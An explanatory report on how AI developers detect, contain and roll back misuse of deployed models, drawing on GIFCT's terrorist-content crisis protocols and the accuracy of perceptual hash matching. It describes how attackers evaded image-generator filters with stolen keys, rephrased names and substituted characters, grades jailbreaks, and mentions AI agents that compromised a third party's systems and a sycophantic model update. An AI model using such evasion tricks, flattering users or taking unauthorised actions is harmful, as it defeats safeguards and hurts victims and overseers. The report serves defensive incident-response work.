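# Rapid response and rollback for deployed AI models after misuse surfaces

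## What a deployed model consists of and what responding to misuse involves

When a company releases an AI model to the public, some users will do harm with it. People have used chatbots and image generators to run romance scams, break into company networks and make sexual images of real people without their consent. The developer then has to notice the misuse, judge how serious it is, tell whoever needs to know, and repair, restrict or withdraw the system. The harmful use continues until the developer acts, but a hasty response takes a working tool away from people who did nothing wrong, sometimes on evidence that turns out to be weak. Social media companies faced the same dilemma earlier with terrorist videos and abusive images, and AI developers can draw on their procedures and those of cybersecurity.

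### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a model together with its instructions, filters, access rules and records. How fast a developer can respond to misuse depends largely on which of these it has to change.

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers in which it stores what it learned, and they are the central part of a deployed model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described how it updates them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It takes a model that has completed basic training and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models also learn to refuse requests through this kind of training. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that training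 from human feedback steers a model away from harmful answers without necessarily removing its ability to give them. Producing new weights requires more training and testing, and a new base model takes months.

The system instructions, or system prompt, are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation and can rewrite in minutes. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update reached everyone on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI was sure something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours and was possible that quickly only because the previous version was ready to deploy.

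Quick changes can also do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one measure. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after shipping it, as it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two other faults in the same period came from a default setting for how long the model reasons and from a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. Users thought the Claude model had got worse, but the faults were in the software around it.

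Classifiers are smaller automated systems that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. Making an existing classifier stricter may only require changing a setting, but it needs training to recognise a new trick. In June 2026, Anthropic needed about two weeks to build a classifier against one newly reported way round the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

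Account and access controls determine who may use the model, how much, and with which tools. A developer can ban an account or revoke an API key (the secret code a customer's software uses to identify itself) almost at once. Some of these controls depend on earlier training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users flagged as high risk. Because OpenAI did this slow work before release, it can later tighten the limits for one user without changing the model's weights.

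Logs are the stored records of what users asked and what the model answered. They don't stop misuse by themselves, but they let a developer find out who else used a trick and for how long. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 for this reason, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy had real downsides with customers. OpenAI lets eligible business customers of Astra apply for zero data retention. A developer cannot create a log after the fact, so each exemption limits what a later investigation can establish.

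The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, distinguishes protections built into the model from those in the system around it. The distinction matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers, account rules or logs. O'Brien et al. exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable.

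### Misuse, malfunction and breach

Misuse occurs when a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages to its targets, build fake dating profiles and forge legal notices. ChatGPT was translating as it should, and an affectionate message looks the same whether or not the sender is running a scam. This helps explain why the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

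The sycophantic GPT-4o was a malfunction, not misuse by its users. The fault began on a known date, so OpenAI could go back to the version before it. Rollback seldom fixes misuse so easily, because the earlier version can usually be misused in the same way. Last month's model, for example, would translate the scammers' messages just as well.

A security breach is unauthorised entry into systems or accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors. The theft exposed a weakness in the vendors' security, not in any model. The case also became one of misuse when the thieves used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

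One incident was both a security breach and a misuse of the model. In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys then appeared on an anonymous message board, which led to a company-wide response and a lawsuit. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group responsible had collected keys that customers had left exposed in public, altered what the service would do, and resold access with instructions. Microsoft both replaced the keys and repaired its filters. Replacing the keys alone would have let any paying customer use the same methods of getting around the filters, and repairing the filters alone would have left the stolen keys working.

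An incident can also combine malfunction and breach without anyone misusing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI now plans separately for malicious users and for a model that takes unauthorised actions.

Companies draw these distinctions differently. Jolanda Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety department, separates cybersecurity incidents from "AI incidents", which include both false statements by a model and misinformation that people make with one. These categories work for deciding which team should respond but are too coarse for choosing a remedy, since the false statement is a malfunction and the misinformation is misuse.

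### Why some misuse appears only after release

Developers test their models before release, often at length. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Within three days of the release, the US government knew of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The discovery of a bypass was not surprising, though its seriousness is disputed.

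Testing before release misses some misuse partly because a test team is much smaller than the public. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess them all beforehand. Some forms of misuse also depend on conditions that a test lacks, such as other companies' software or a patient adversary. The people behind the celebrity images worked by trial and error. When a filter rejected a name, they typed a physical description, and when it rejected a word, they swapped letters for subscripts. Microsoft counted thousands of malicious prompts.

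A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights. Outsiders can connect it to new tools, or write programs that call it repeatedly so that it completes long tasks unaided. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of an invented company that raises its hourly prompt limit at customers' request. The higher limit makes self-running agents practical for the first time, and a political group uses them to destabilise a small country. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a real case with a similar mechanism, though not the same outcome, in which a suspected state-sponsored campaign used AI to carry out attacks with little human direction. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

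A deployed system also includes safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. One such safeguard, a classifier, can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Blocking a harmless request is called a false positive, as is banning an innocent user. Reducing misses generally increases false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin.

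A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole range. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. OpenAI's test results fit that view. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Those prompts were designed to defeat refusals, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, and classifiers provide a further safeguard when the model doesn't refuse. Even so, someone with time to keep trying still has a chance of getting through.

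Content moderation also uses hashes to recognise material that someone has already identified. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Changing a single pixel of a picture completely changes an ordinary hash. A perceptual hash stays similar when someone crops, compresses or lightly edits the picture, so a platform can catch altered copies without storing the original. Unlike a hash, a classifier can make a guess about an image nobody has seen before.

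### Sharing, reporting and responding

An incident here means an event or finding that calls for more than routine moderation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people who discuss AI incidents often confuse.

Information sharing goes on whether or not an incident has occurred. Developers, researchers and governments exchange warnings and findings in several directions, usually by choice, and they stop if they fear that being open will lead to penalties or lawsuits. The Forum's members have had an agreement of this kind since March 2025. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. The information generally goes one way, from company to authority, and usually a law or an order requires the report. Incident response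 is the work of containing the harm, reducing it and recovering, in real time and often with poor information. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, with outside help in serious cases.

In the Cambodian scam case, the lead from WhatsApp was information sharing and the bans were response. OpenAI also passed indicators to the authorities, which could count as either information sharing or voluntary reporting under the Forum's definitions, so the boundary between the two is less clear in practice.

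The Forum insists on it because confusion produces bad rules. If joining a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less. A deadline that assumes the company already knows the root cause will produce unreliable reports. Receiving reports also does not give an authority the staff to act on them. The Forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident because, it argues, broad ones make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Its members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, so narrow definitions also suit them. A narrow definition can leave out the early signs that an outsider would want to see. The Forum answers that companies will share those through voluntary channels, but that depends on their willingness to do so.

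### The four-stage cycle

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy developed a framework that is still useful for responding to misuse. They adapted it from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on computer security incidents and divided the work into four stages.

In preparation, before anything goes wrong, the developer works out how people might cause serious harm with the model, decides what evidence will trigger action, writes a plan that lists who may make which decisions, and agrees with customers on what they will fall back on if the service stops. In monitoring and analysis, staff and automated tools watch for those triggers and sort the alerts into real incidents, false alarms and benign positives. Benign positives are correct alerts about authorised activity, such as a test by the company's own staff. Real incidents go to people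 with the authority to act.

Execution begins with that decision. The developer alerts the relevant authorities and partners, determines how severe the matter is, and applies a correction, from a ban on one user to a full shutdown. The paper distinguishes containment, which limits the harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. For example, disabling the account of a user who obtained a dangerous pathogen design from a model is containment, but it fails if the user has already shared the design. Remediation still matters because the next user could ask for the same thing. It is also slower, since the developer has to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

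Recovery and follow-up cover restoring service, notifying and refunding customers, and reviewing what happened and why earlier checks missed it. The findings inform preparation for future incidents.

The paper addresses catastrophes on the scale of millions of deaths, and its three case studies are hypothetical. Most of the misuse that developers have documented since is much smaller, and the response does not always follow the paper's stages in order. Microsoft's team revoked the first stolen key while the problem still looked isolated. Revoking it took little effort and was easy to reverse, so the team could do it before finishing the analysis.

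## Crisis protocols in content moderation, from Christchurch to 2026

A crisis protocol is a plan that several organisations agree on before an emergency so that they don't have to negotiate during one. It has five parts: a trigger, a named person or body that decides whether events meet it, a channel for exchanging information, a formal end, and a debrief to establish what went wrong. In March 2019 the largest social media companies already shared a database of hashes, but they had no joint protocol for using it in a crisis.

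### What failed at Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. Sonderby, the company's deputy general counsel, wrote that the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. But Jared Holt, a journalist at Right Wing Watch, said he had reported the stream while it was live, according to Business Insider.

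Facebook took the video down within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. The police contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., 48 minutes after receiving their first emergency call, according to a police spokeswoman's statement published by Good Morning America.

Facebook's procedures explain part of the delay. Reviewers prioritized reports about live video because they might still be able to send help. They gave recently ended broadcasts the same priority only if the user had reported a suicide. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* explains that the people who reported the Christchurch video chose other categories, so their reports went through different procedures.

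The company's classifiers missed the stream too. Rosen, a vice-president at Facebook, wrote that the classifiers needed thousands of examples to learn from, and that footage of this kind was rare. He also worried that if they flagged thousands of streamed video games, reviewers could miss a real attack. Rosen rejected a broadcast delay like the ones television stations use. He argued that with millions of live broadcasts a day, a delay wouldn't solve the problem and would slow down the user reports that reviewers relied on.

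Copies of the video did more damage than the live broadcast. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million at upload and removed roughly 300,000, about one in five, after they had appeared. Facebook gave no view count for the copies. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original video, so it is a poor measure of how many people saw the attack.

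Matching failed on so many copies because people kept changing the video. Some edited it to evade detection. Others changed it without that aim, by filming a television screen with a phone or recutting the footage for a website. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants and turned to an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack instead of the picture. It also banned every version, including clips in news reports and in posts condemning the killer.

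### The Content Incident Protocol

Facebook passed the variants to other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Four technology companies founded this organisation in 2017, and it had 44 members by November 2026. After Christchurch its members wrote the rules that they had lacked. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* set four conditions, all of which had to hold:

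- A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event has taken place in the real world.
- The perpetrator or an accomplice has streamed or recorded video of it.
- The video depicts murder or attempted murder.
- The video is spreading on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that its arrival there appears inevitable.

Someone who has seen the video and knows where it is circulating can quickly check most of the conditions, and only the last one involves a forecast. Nobody has to establish the attacker's motive or wait for a certain number of copies to appear.

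Only GIFCT's Operating Board, on which member companies sit, could activate the protocol. Once the Board declared an incident, members could add hashes of the attacker's video to the shared database, and GIFCT informed all members and the relevant governments. The incident ended when members could confirm that the volume of material and its potential impact had noticeably fallen, and a debrief followed. GIFCT rehearsed the protocol at Europol's headquarters in The Hague in September 2019. The Board first activated it on 9 October, after a man streamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT held a second rehearsal in Wellington that December.

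*Incident Response* (GIFCT, 2022) describes two lower tiers that GIFCT added in 2021. The middle tier, the Content Incident, covered photographs, audio or text from a perpetrator that depicted the violence, and it also let members share hashes. The lowest tier, the Incident, covered attacks where nobody yet knew what the material showed, or which were attracting international attention or seemed to have a large online element. At that level members shared information but not hashes. By June 2022 GIFCT members had alerted one another to more than 270 violent events and had activated the top tier, the Content Incident Protocol, for only three.

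### Buffalo and Louisville

The third of those was Buffalo, New York, where a gunman murdered ten people on Saturday 14 May 2022 and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the stream within two minutes, according to *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022). Four days before the attack, GIFCT had run an exercise in which members practised activating the protocol.

Members were already exchanging information when GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to a notice it updated over the following days (GIFCT, 2022). GIFCT alerted all members, the US government and its own Independent Advisory Committee, and members began to add hashes. It published its first notice at 6:04 p.m., 72 minutes after activation. GIFCT ended the protocol at 6:31 p.m. on Sunday, after nearly 26 hours, because of the time since the attack and members' reports about attempts to upload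 new versions. Members could still add hashes after that.

This timeline starts at activation. GIFCT doesn't state when a member first saw the video or when the Board began considering it, so outsiders can't work out how long the decision took. That would be the most useful number for anyone designing a similar protocol.

During the activation, members added about 870 visually distinct items, about 740 images and 130 videos. Each item is a cluster of hashes for images or videos that look the same or nearly the same. GIFCT took the total as a sign of significant efforts to produce altered versions, but acknowledged that the total did not measure views, uploads or reach. The total also depends on how diligently members looked for variants and shared them.

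The database did not yet accept hashes of attackers' manifestos in PDF form or of links to terrorist material, although GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would. Members could share hashes of images and videos that featured the manifesto, but not of the PDF. They also had no shared hashes for detecting links to copies of the video on sites outside GIFCT. A copy of the Christchurch video had begun to spread through such a link three years earlier.

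Paul Ash, who coordinated New Zealand's work on the Christchurch Call, an international commitment to act against terrorist material online, said the Buffalo footage had not gone viral as the Christchurch footage had. He gave part of the credit to GIFCT's quick activation (RNZ, *New online tools helped stop Buffalo shooting from going 'viral'*, 2022). His evidence, given very soon after the attack, was that New Zealand agencies were not seeing the material in their feeds. He may well have been right about the spread, but the cause is harder to establish, because Twitch had stopped the Buffalo broadcast within two minutes without needing a protocol, while Facebook's Christchurch broadcast had run for 17. A week after the Buffalo attack, Kramer still described copies reappearing on other platforms.

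On 10 April 2023, a man streamed his attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky. GIFCT activated the protocol at 12:02 p.m. and ended it at 4:00 the next morning. Members added only about three hashes, all of one video (GIFCT, 2023).

The hash counts don't show whether the response to Buffalo or Louisville was more successful, or whether Louisville was a false alarm. Louisville's three hashes could mean that platforms removed the video before anyone altered it, that few people wanted to share it, or that members found variants and didn't submit them. The activation was consistent with GIFCT's rules, which asked what the video depicted and whether it had reached a member's platform. At noon on the day of the attack, nobody could have known whether Louisville would turn out like Buffalo.

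### Why GIFCT replaced the tiers

GIFCT reviewed the whole framework with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism. Participants were concerned about AI-generated material appearing around attacks. They also saw more violence from people who had radicalised themselves or belonged to accelerationist movements, which hope to hasten the collapse of society. In September 2025, GIFCT launched a simpler framework intended to cover a broader range of harms (GIFCT, 2025).

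GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three "non-hierarchical" types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker has produced material about the attack, and it is the only type that allows hashes of that material to be added to the database. A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but made no media during the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events whose facts are very unclear or that have no obvious end, and GIFCT can change it to another type as it learns more.

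The old tiers ranked incidents largely by medium, with video at the top. GIFCT's figures suggest that this ranking poorly predicted the work that followed. In 2022 GIFCT placed a killing in Udaipur, India, in the middle tier. By the end of 2025 that incident accounted for 119,764 hashes in the database, more than any other, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Christchurch accounted for 90,772 and Buffalo for 46,280. The new types classify incidents by the help members need, without predicting how serious each will become.

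GIFCT has activated the new framework far more often than the old one. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 63 activations from March 2019 to 10 November 2026, including 14 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. The 2026 activations were 11 Incident Advisories, 10 Perpetrator Content Incidents and seven Digital Footprint Incidents. From 2019 to the end of 2025, GIFCT had opened the database to perpetrators' material only 13 times. Six of the 10 Perpetrator Content Incidents in 2026 came between 14 September and 21 October.

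Attackers may be recording themselves more often, but the definitions changed in late 2025 and GIFCT gained members, so the rise is not a reliable measure of violence. In 2025 members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents, about eight for every activation. A comparable figure for 2026 would help show whether GIFCT is seeing more attacks or activating more readily.

The number of items members share remains unpredictable. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) reported about 6,681 after a stabbing near Moscow, the first Perpetrator Content Incident. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reported about 826 after the October 2026 attack in Kuching, Malaysia. GIFCT's notices on San Diego (2026), Rome and Montreal reported much lower totals.

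| Attack | Time from activation to end | Visually distinct items added |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 25 h 39 min | about 870 |
| Louisville, April 2023 | 15 h 58 min | 1 (about 3 hashes) |
| Moscow Oblast, December 2025 | 31 h 34 min | about 6,681 |
| San Diego, May 2026 | 45 h 39 min | about 110 |
| Montreal, June 2026 | 34 h 29 min | about 6 |
| Rome, September 2026 | 23 h 8 min | about 42 |
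| Kuching, October 2026 | 31 h 8 min | about 826 |

The length of an activation bears little relation to the number of items. GIFCT kept the protocol active longer for six items from Montreal than for 870 from Buffalo. The counts may also use inconsistent units. GIFCT's annual report lists 6,652 hashes for the Moscow attack at the end of 2025, fewer than the 6,681 items in the notice, though each item should have at least one hash. Members may have deleted some hashes in the two weeks between the notice and the year-end count, or GIFCT may use "item" and "hash" loosely.

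Activation isn't always quick. GIFCT lists the San Diego attack under 18 May but activated the protocol at 11:18 a.m. Eastern time on 19 May. It doesn't explain in its notice whether the video surfaced late or the decision took that long.

### Government protocols and outside criticism

Governments also have crisis protocols. The New Zealand government led a comparison of them for a GIFCT working group, published in *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022). The oldest, the United Kingdom's, dates from 2017, the year of the Manchester Arena bombing. The European Union and the Christchurch Call developed theirs in the second half of 2019. All are voluntary, and none overrides existing law. The government protocols mainly improve communication between officials and online companies, while GIFCT's helps companies find the material. In the Louisville case, GIFCT alerted representatives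 of both the EU and the Christchurch Call protocols.

The EU and Christchurch Call protocols apply only to material linked to a suspected terrorist or violent extremist attack. GIFCT's protocol also covers "mass violence", because a link to terrorism can be hard to establish early on. GIFCT can therefore act sooner, while the motive is still uncertain, but it will sometimes respond to attacks that turn out to have nothing to do with terrorism.

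Critics have objected to how GIFCT is run and to what its work may lead companies to remove. Kramer pointed out that GIFCT's members fund it and that employees of its founding companies governed it, and he doubted it had the power or incentive to demand changes from them. He also thought companies could use their membership as an excuse, since GIFCT tells them about harmful material but can't make them act on it. X, formerly Twitter and one of the founders, left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

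Access to the database is also limited to GIFCT and companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement, so a journalist or researcher whose post disappears cannot check the database for an error. Matching by hash can remove legitimate posts because a hash identifies a picture but not the reason for posting it. A news report and a tribute to the killer can contain the same frame. In GIFCT (2023), a working group urged organisations to consider how removing content and accounts affects human rights, and noted that discussions of the subject often leave out marginalised communities.

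GIFCT's main answer is that a match doesn't remove anything by itself. Each member checks the material against its own rules and decides what to do. Ash had described platforms taking matched material down automatically. GIFCT doesn't require this, though some platforms may choose to do it, as Facebook did on its own services after Christchurch. How well this arrangement protects users depends on how carefully members review matches, and GIFCT doesn't report false positives in its notices. Members can also leave feedback on one another's hashes. Nearly all of that feedback has agreed with the original label, but only about 2% of hashes had any by the end of 2025.

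GIFCT has made some changes to its governance. Discord and Twitch won elected seats on the Operating Board for 2026, and GIFCT (2026) reported that it was opening another seat. Civil society held a majority on the GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee, although the Board decided its composition. GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council on its *News* page in November 2026. It also invites governments and civil society to a debrief after each Perpetrator Content Incident. Outsiders can give their views through these channels, but the companies still decide when to activate the protocol.

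### What carries over to an AI model

GIFCT's protocol depends on a recognisable file. Some misuse of AI also produces such files. Platforms could have hashed the sexualised celebrity images in the Microsoft case, for example, but the people with the stolen keys could have made more. When a jailbreak gets a model to help with a cyberattack, the harmful thing is a capability that users can reach with differently worded prompts each time.

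The trigger is therefore the hardest part to copy. Staff can confirm that a video shows a murder by watching it, but to judge a reported jailbreak they have to reproduce it, find out how widely it works, and ask whether the answers give an attacker anything he couldn't easily get elsewhere. A developer that waits for all of this before activating its protocol will often be late. GIFCT leaves motive out of its trigger, and a developer could similarly leave out the slower questions. It would activate once staff had confirmed that the method works on the current version and that the answers belong to a category the developer has already classed as dangerous, which they can check within an hour or so.

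A trigger that loose makes sense only if activating the protocol has few consequences for users. When GIFCT activated its protocol for Louisville, it opened the database and alerted people, but users were affected only if a platform decided to remove a post. An AI developer can likewise separate the decision to activate from the decision to restrict users. On activation, staff would assemble, preserve the logs and open channels to outsiders, but they would need stronger evidence to restrict users. If activation automatically meant withdrawing the model, staff would have good reason to hesitate.

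Choosing who decides should be easier for a single AI developer than for GIFCT, which needs a board because its members are separate companies, often competitors. A developer controls its own model and can give the authority to one person, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The choice is no longer simple when several developers share a weakness, or when a government disagrees with the company about how serious the weakness is.

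AI developers can only partly copy the way platforms share information in a crisis. A hash lets one platform help another identify a video without sending it, and nobody can easily turn the hash back into the footage. Jailbreaks have no equally safe equivalent, because a description precise enough for another developer to test may also be precise enough to use. The other developer's model also might not have the same weakness. Developers can still warn one another, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do, but each then has to test its own models.

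GIFCT's rule for ending an incident is a poor fit for misuse of AI models. GIFCT ends an incident when fewer people try to upload new versions of the content, which is reasonable when the attack is over and the remaining harm comes from copies. But someone who has learned a jailbreak can keep it for months and use it once. Fewer attempts in the logs might mean that people have lost interest, or that they have found a wording the classifier doesn't detect. A developer would do better to end the incident when a patch has withstood both the original method and deliberate variations on it, and staff have searched the logs for earlier use.

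The debrief needs the least adaptation, though GIFCT's published accounts omit two things an AI developer should record from the start: when someone first noticed the problem and how many harmless users the response affected. After Buffalo, GIFCT could publicly admit that it had no hashes for PDFs or links, but a developer that described an unpatched jailbreak in the same detail would teach people to use it. The developer therefore has to patch the jailbreak before publishing the full account.

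## Shared hash databases and what AI developers can share

GIFCT's members used perceptual hashes to find copies of the Buffalo video, and child-protection organisations have older databases that work similarly. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), Anthropic joined the group in 2025, along with TikTok, Roblox and four other platforms. Whether AI developers could share jailbreaks the same way depends on what a hash can match and how often it produces a false match.

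### How a picture becomes a string of bits

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (Ofcom, 2022), from the UK's communications regulator, gives a simple example. A program turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five squares by five. For each square it writes a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average, and these 25 digits are the hash. Saving the photograph in another format hardly changes which squares are bright, so the digits stay the same or nearly the same.

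PDQ, a hash function that Facebook (now Meta) published in 2019, uses wave patterns instead of squares. The program converts the picture to grey and reduces it to 64 by 64 points. It then describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, and keeps the strengths of 256 of the broadest patterns. Strengths above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, which gives a string of 256 bits. Compression and resizing mostly damage fine detail, which the hash leaves out.

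To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their strings differ. For example, the strings 10110 and 10011 differ at two positions. Two unrelated pictures should differ at about 128 of PDQ's 256 positions, since each bit has about an even chance of differing. A platform picks a threshold and treats any pair at or below it as a match. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) reported in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that PDQ's developers considered a difference of 30 bits or fewer a confident match.

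Companies can only compare hashes that came from the same function. This is one reason Facebook gave PDQ away. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Facebook, 2019), the company said it wanted different hash-sharing systems to be able to work together.

An exact hash, such as MD5, almost never produces a false match by accident, but it misses every altered copy. Dalins and colleagues, who worked with the Australian Federal Police, pointed out that each copy the software misses is another abusive image an officer has to look at.

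Perceptual hashes don't identify what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers might.

### What a looser threshold costs

Altering an abusive photograph can change its hash, so that it no longer exactly matches the one in a database. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) measured the size of this change for 250,000 photographs. For PDQ, the average distances between the original and altered hashes work out at about 2 bits for heavy compression, 18 for a thumbnail, 26 for a small watermark, 83 for trimming 5% off each edge and 127 for a mirror image.

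With a threshold of 30, the platform catches the compressed copy, the thumbnail and the watermarked copy. It needs a threshold of about 85 to catch the trimmed one too. But *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye, 2021) roughly estimates how many innocent pictures PDQ would flag at such thresholds if it were used to check all 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day against a database of 100,000 entries.

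| Bits that may differ | Copies caught in the example | Innocent images flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | compressed, thumbnail, watermarked | no estimate |
| 70 | compressed, thumbnail, watermarked | about 1 million |
| 85 | compressed, thumbnail, watermarked, trimmed | about 130 million |
| 90 | compressed, thumbnail, watermarked, trimmed | about 1.6 billion |

The number of false matches is large because the system compares every picture with every entry, for a total of 450 trillion comparisons a day. At that volume, about two errors per billion comparisons are enough to flag a million innocent images. At 90 bits, the system would flag more than a third of all the pictures people sent. A hash function's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the database, and a database that produces few false matches today can produce too many as it grows.

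The example uses averages, and real copies vary, so even at 85 bits the platform would catch only about half of the trimmed copies. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ at a threshold of 30 on 225,887 abuse images from police investigations. It caught 99.96% of the copies whose file format they had changed, but missed just over half of those with a large, opaque logo added. It caught almost none of the cropped copies.

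No usable threshold catches the mirror image, because its hash is about as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. A platform can also store hashes of flipped and rotated versions, but this slows searches, and each extra hash is another chance for an innocent picture to match. Anyone can get past PDQ with an ordinary photo editor, so hashing works best against people who share a file without trying to disguise it.

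### How accurate is PhotoDNA?

Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, and it remains the most widely used hash function for this. The European Commission has repeated an estimate that it produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, who did not explain how he arrived at it.

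Researchers ran leaked PhotoDNA code on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Microsoft doesn't disclose the threshold it uses, so they tried two recommended in earlier research. At the stricter threshold, only one pair of different pictures matched, but PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the pairs that looked the same to a person. The looser one reduced the misses to 17.8% but raised false matches to 32. The researchers estimated that in a collection of 100 million faces, 0.5% of the pictures would falsely match another at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one.

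These results seem to contradict the claimed rate of one in 50 billion, but part of the gap may come from the unit. Two hundred thousand photographs make about 20 billion pairs, so one false match among them is a rate of one in 20 billion comparisons, which isn't far from the old figure. However, Microsoft and its partners worded their original requirement per image, and the number of correct comparisons doesn't matter to a user whose account is suspended over a false match. The high rate of missed copies is harder to explain.

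The test is limited because celebrity portraits resemble one another more than most pictures do, and nobody has given outside researchers access to real abuse material to repeat it. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% for 2024 after appeals, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider consistent with their estimates. Meta's figure presumably leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

### Who adds entries and what a match requires

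Many companies may search the child-protection hash databases, but only a few trusted organisations, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom, may edit them. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 451,210 reports and added 317,101 images and videos to its list. A company that confirms a match has found illegal material, which it must remove and may be legally required to report.

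Outsiders can hardly audit these lists, because possessing the pictures is a crime. If an organisation adds an innocent picture by mistake, the hash alone won't reveal the error. Ofcom also notes that nobody knows how to convert a database from one hash function to another without the original files. Organisations that deleted those files may therefore have to keep using a function after researchers have exposed its faults. Keeping the function secret makes evasion harder but also prevents outsiders from finding and correcting errors.

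GIFCT lets its member companies add entries to its hash database. The database initially covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which left out most far-right attackers, and GIFCT later widened the criteria. GIFCT (2025) counted 408,000 distinct items by the end of 2024. Each company decides how to respond to a match.

The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, criticised this freedom in *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*. It quoted a case study in which GIFCT stated that a member that finds a match doesn't have to report it or act on it. It concluded that a growing number of hashes was no evidence that companies were removing more material. The objection is sound, although the Project wanted governments to regulate the companies and had its own hashing tool. In its summary of 2025, GIFCT still counts new members and activations, not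 posts that members removed.

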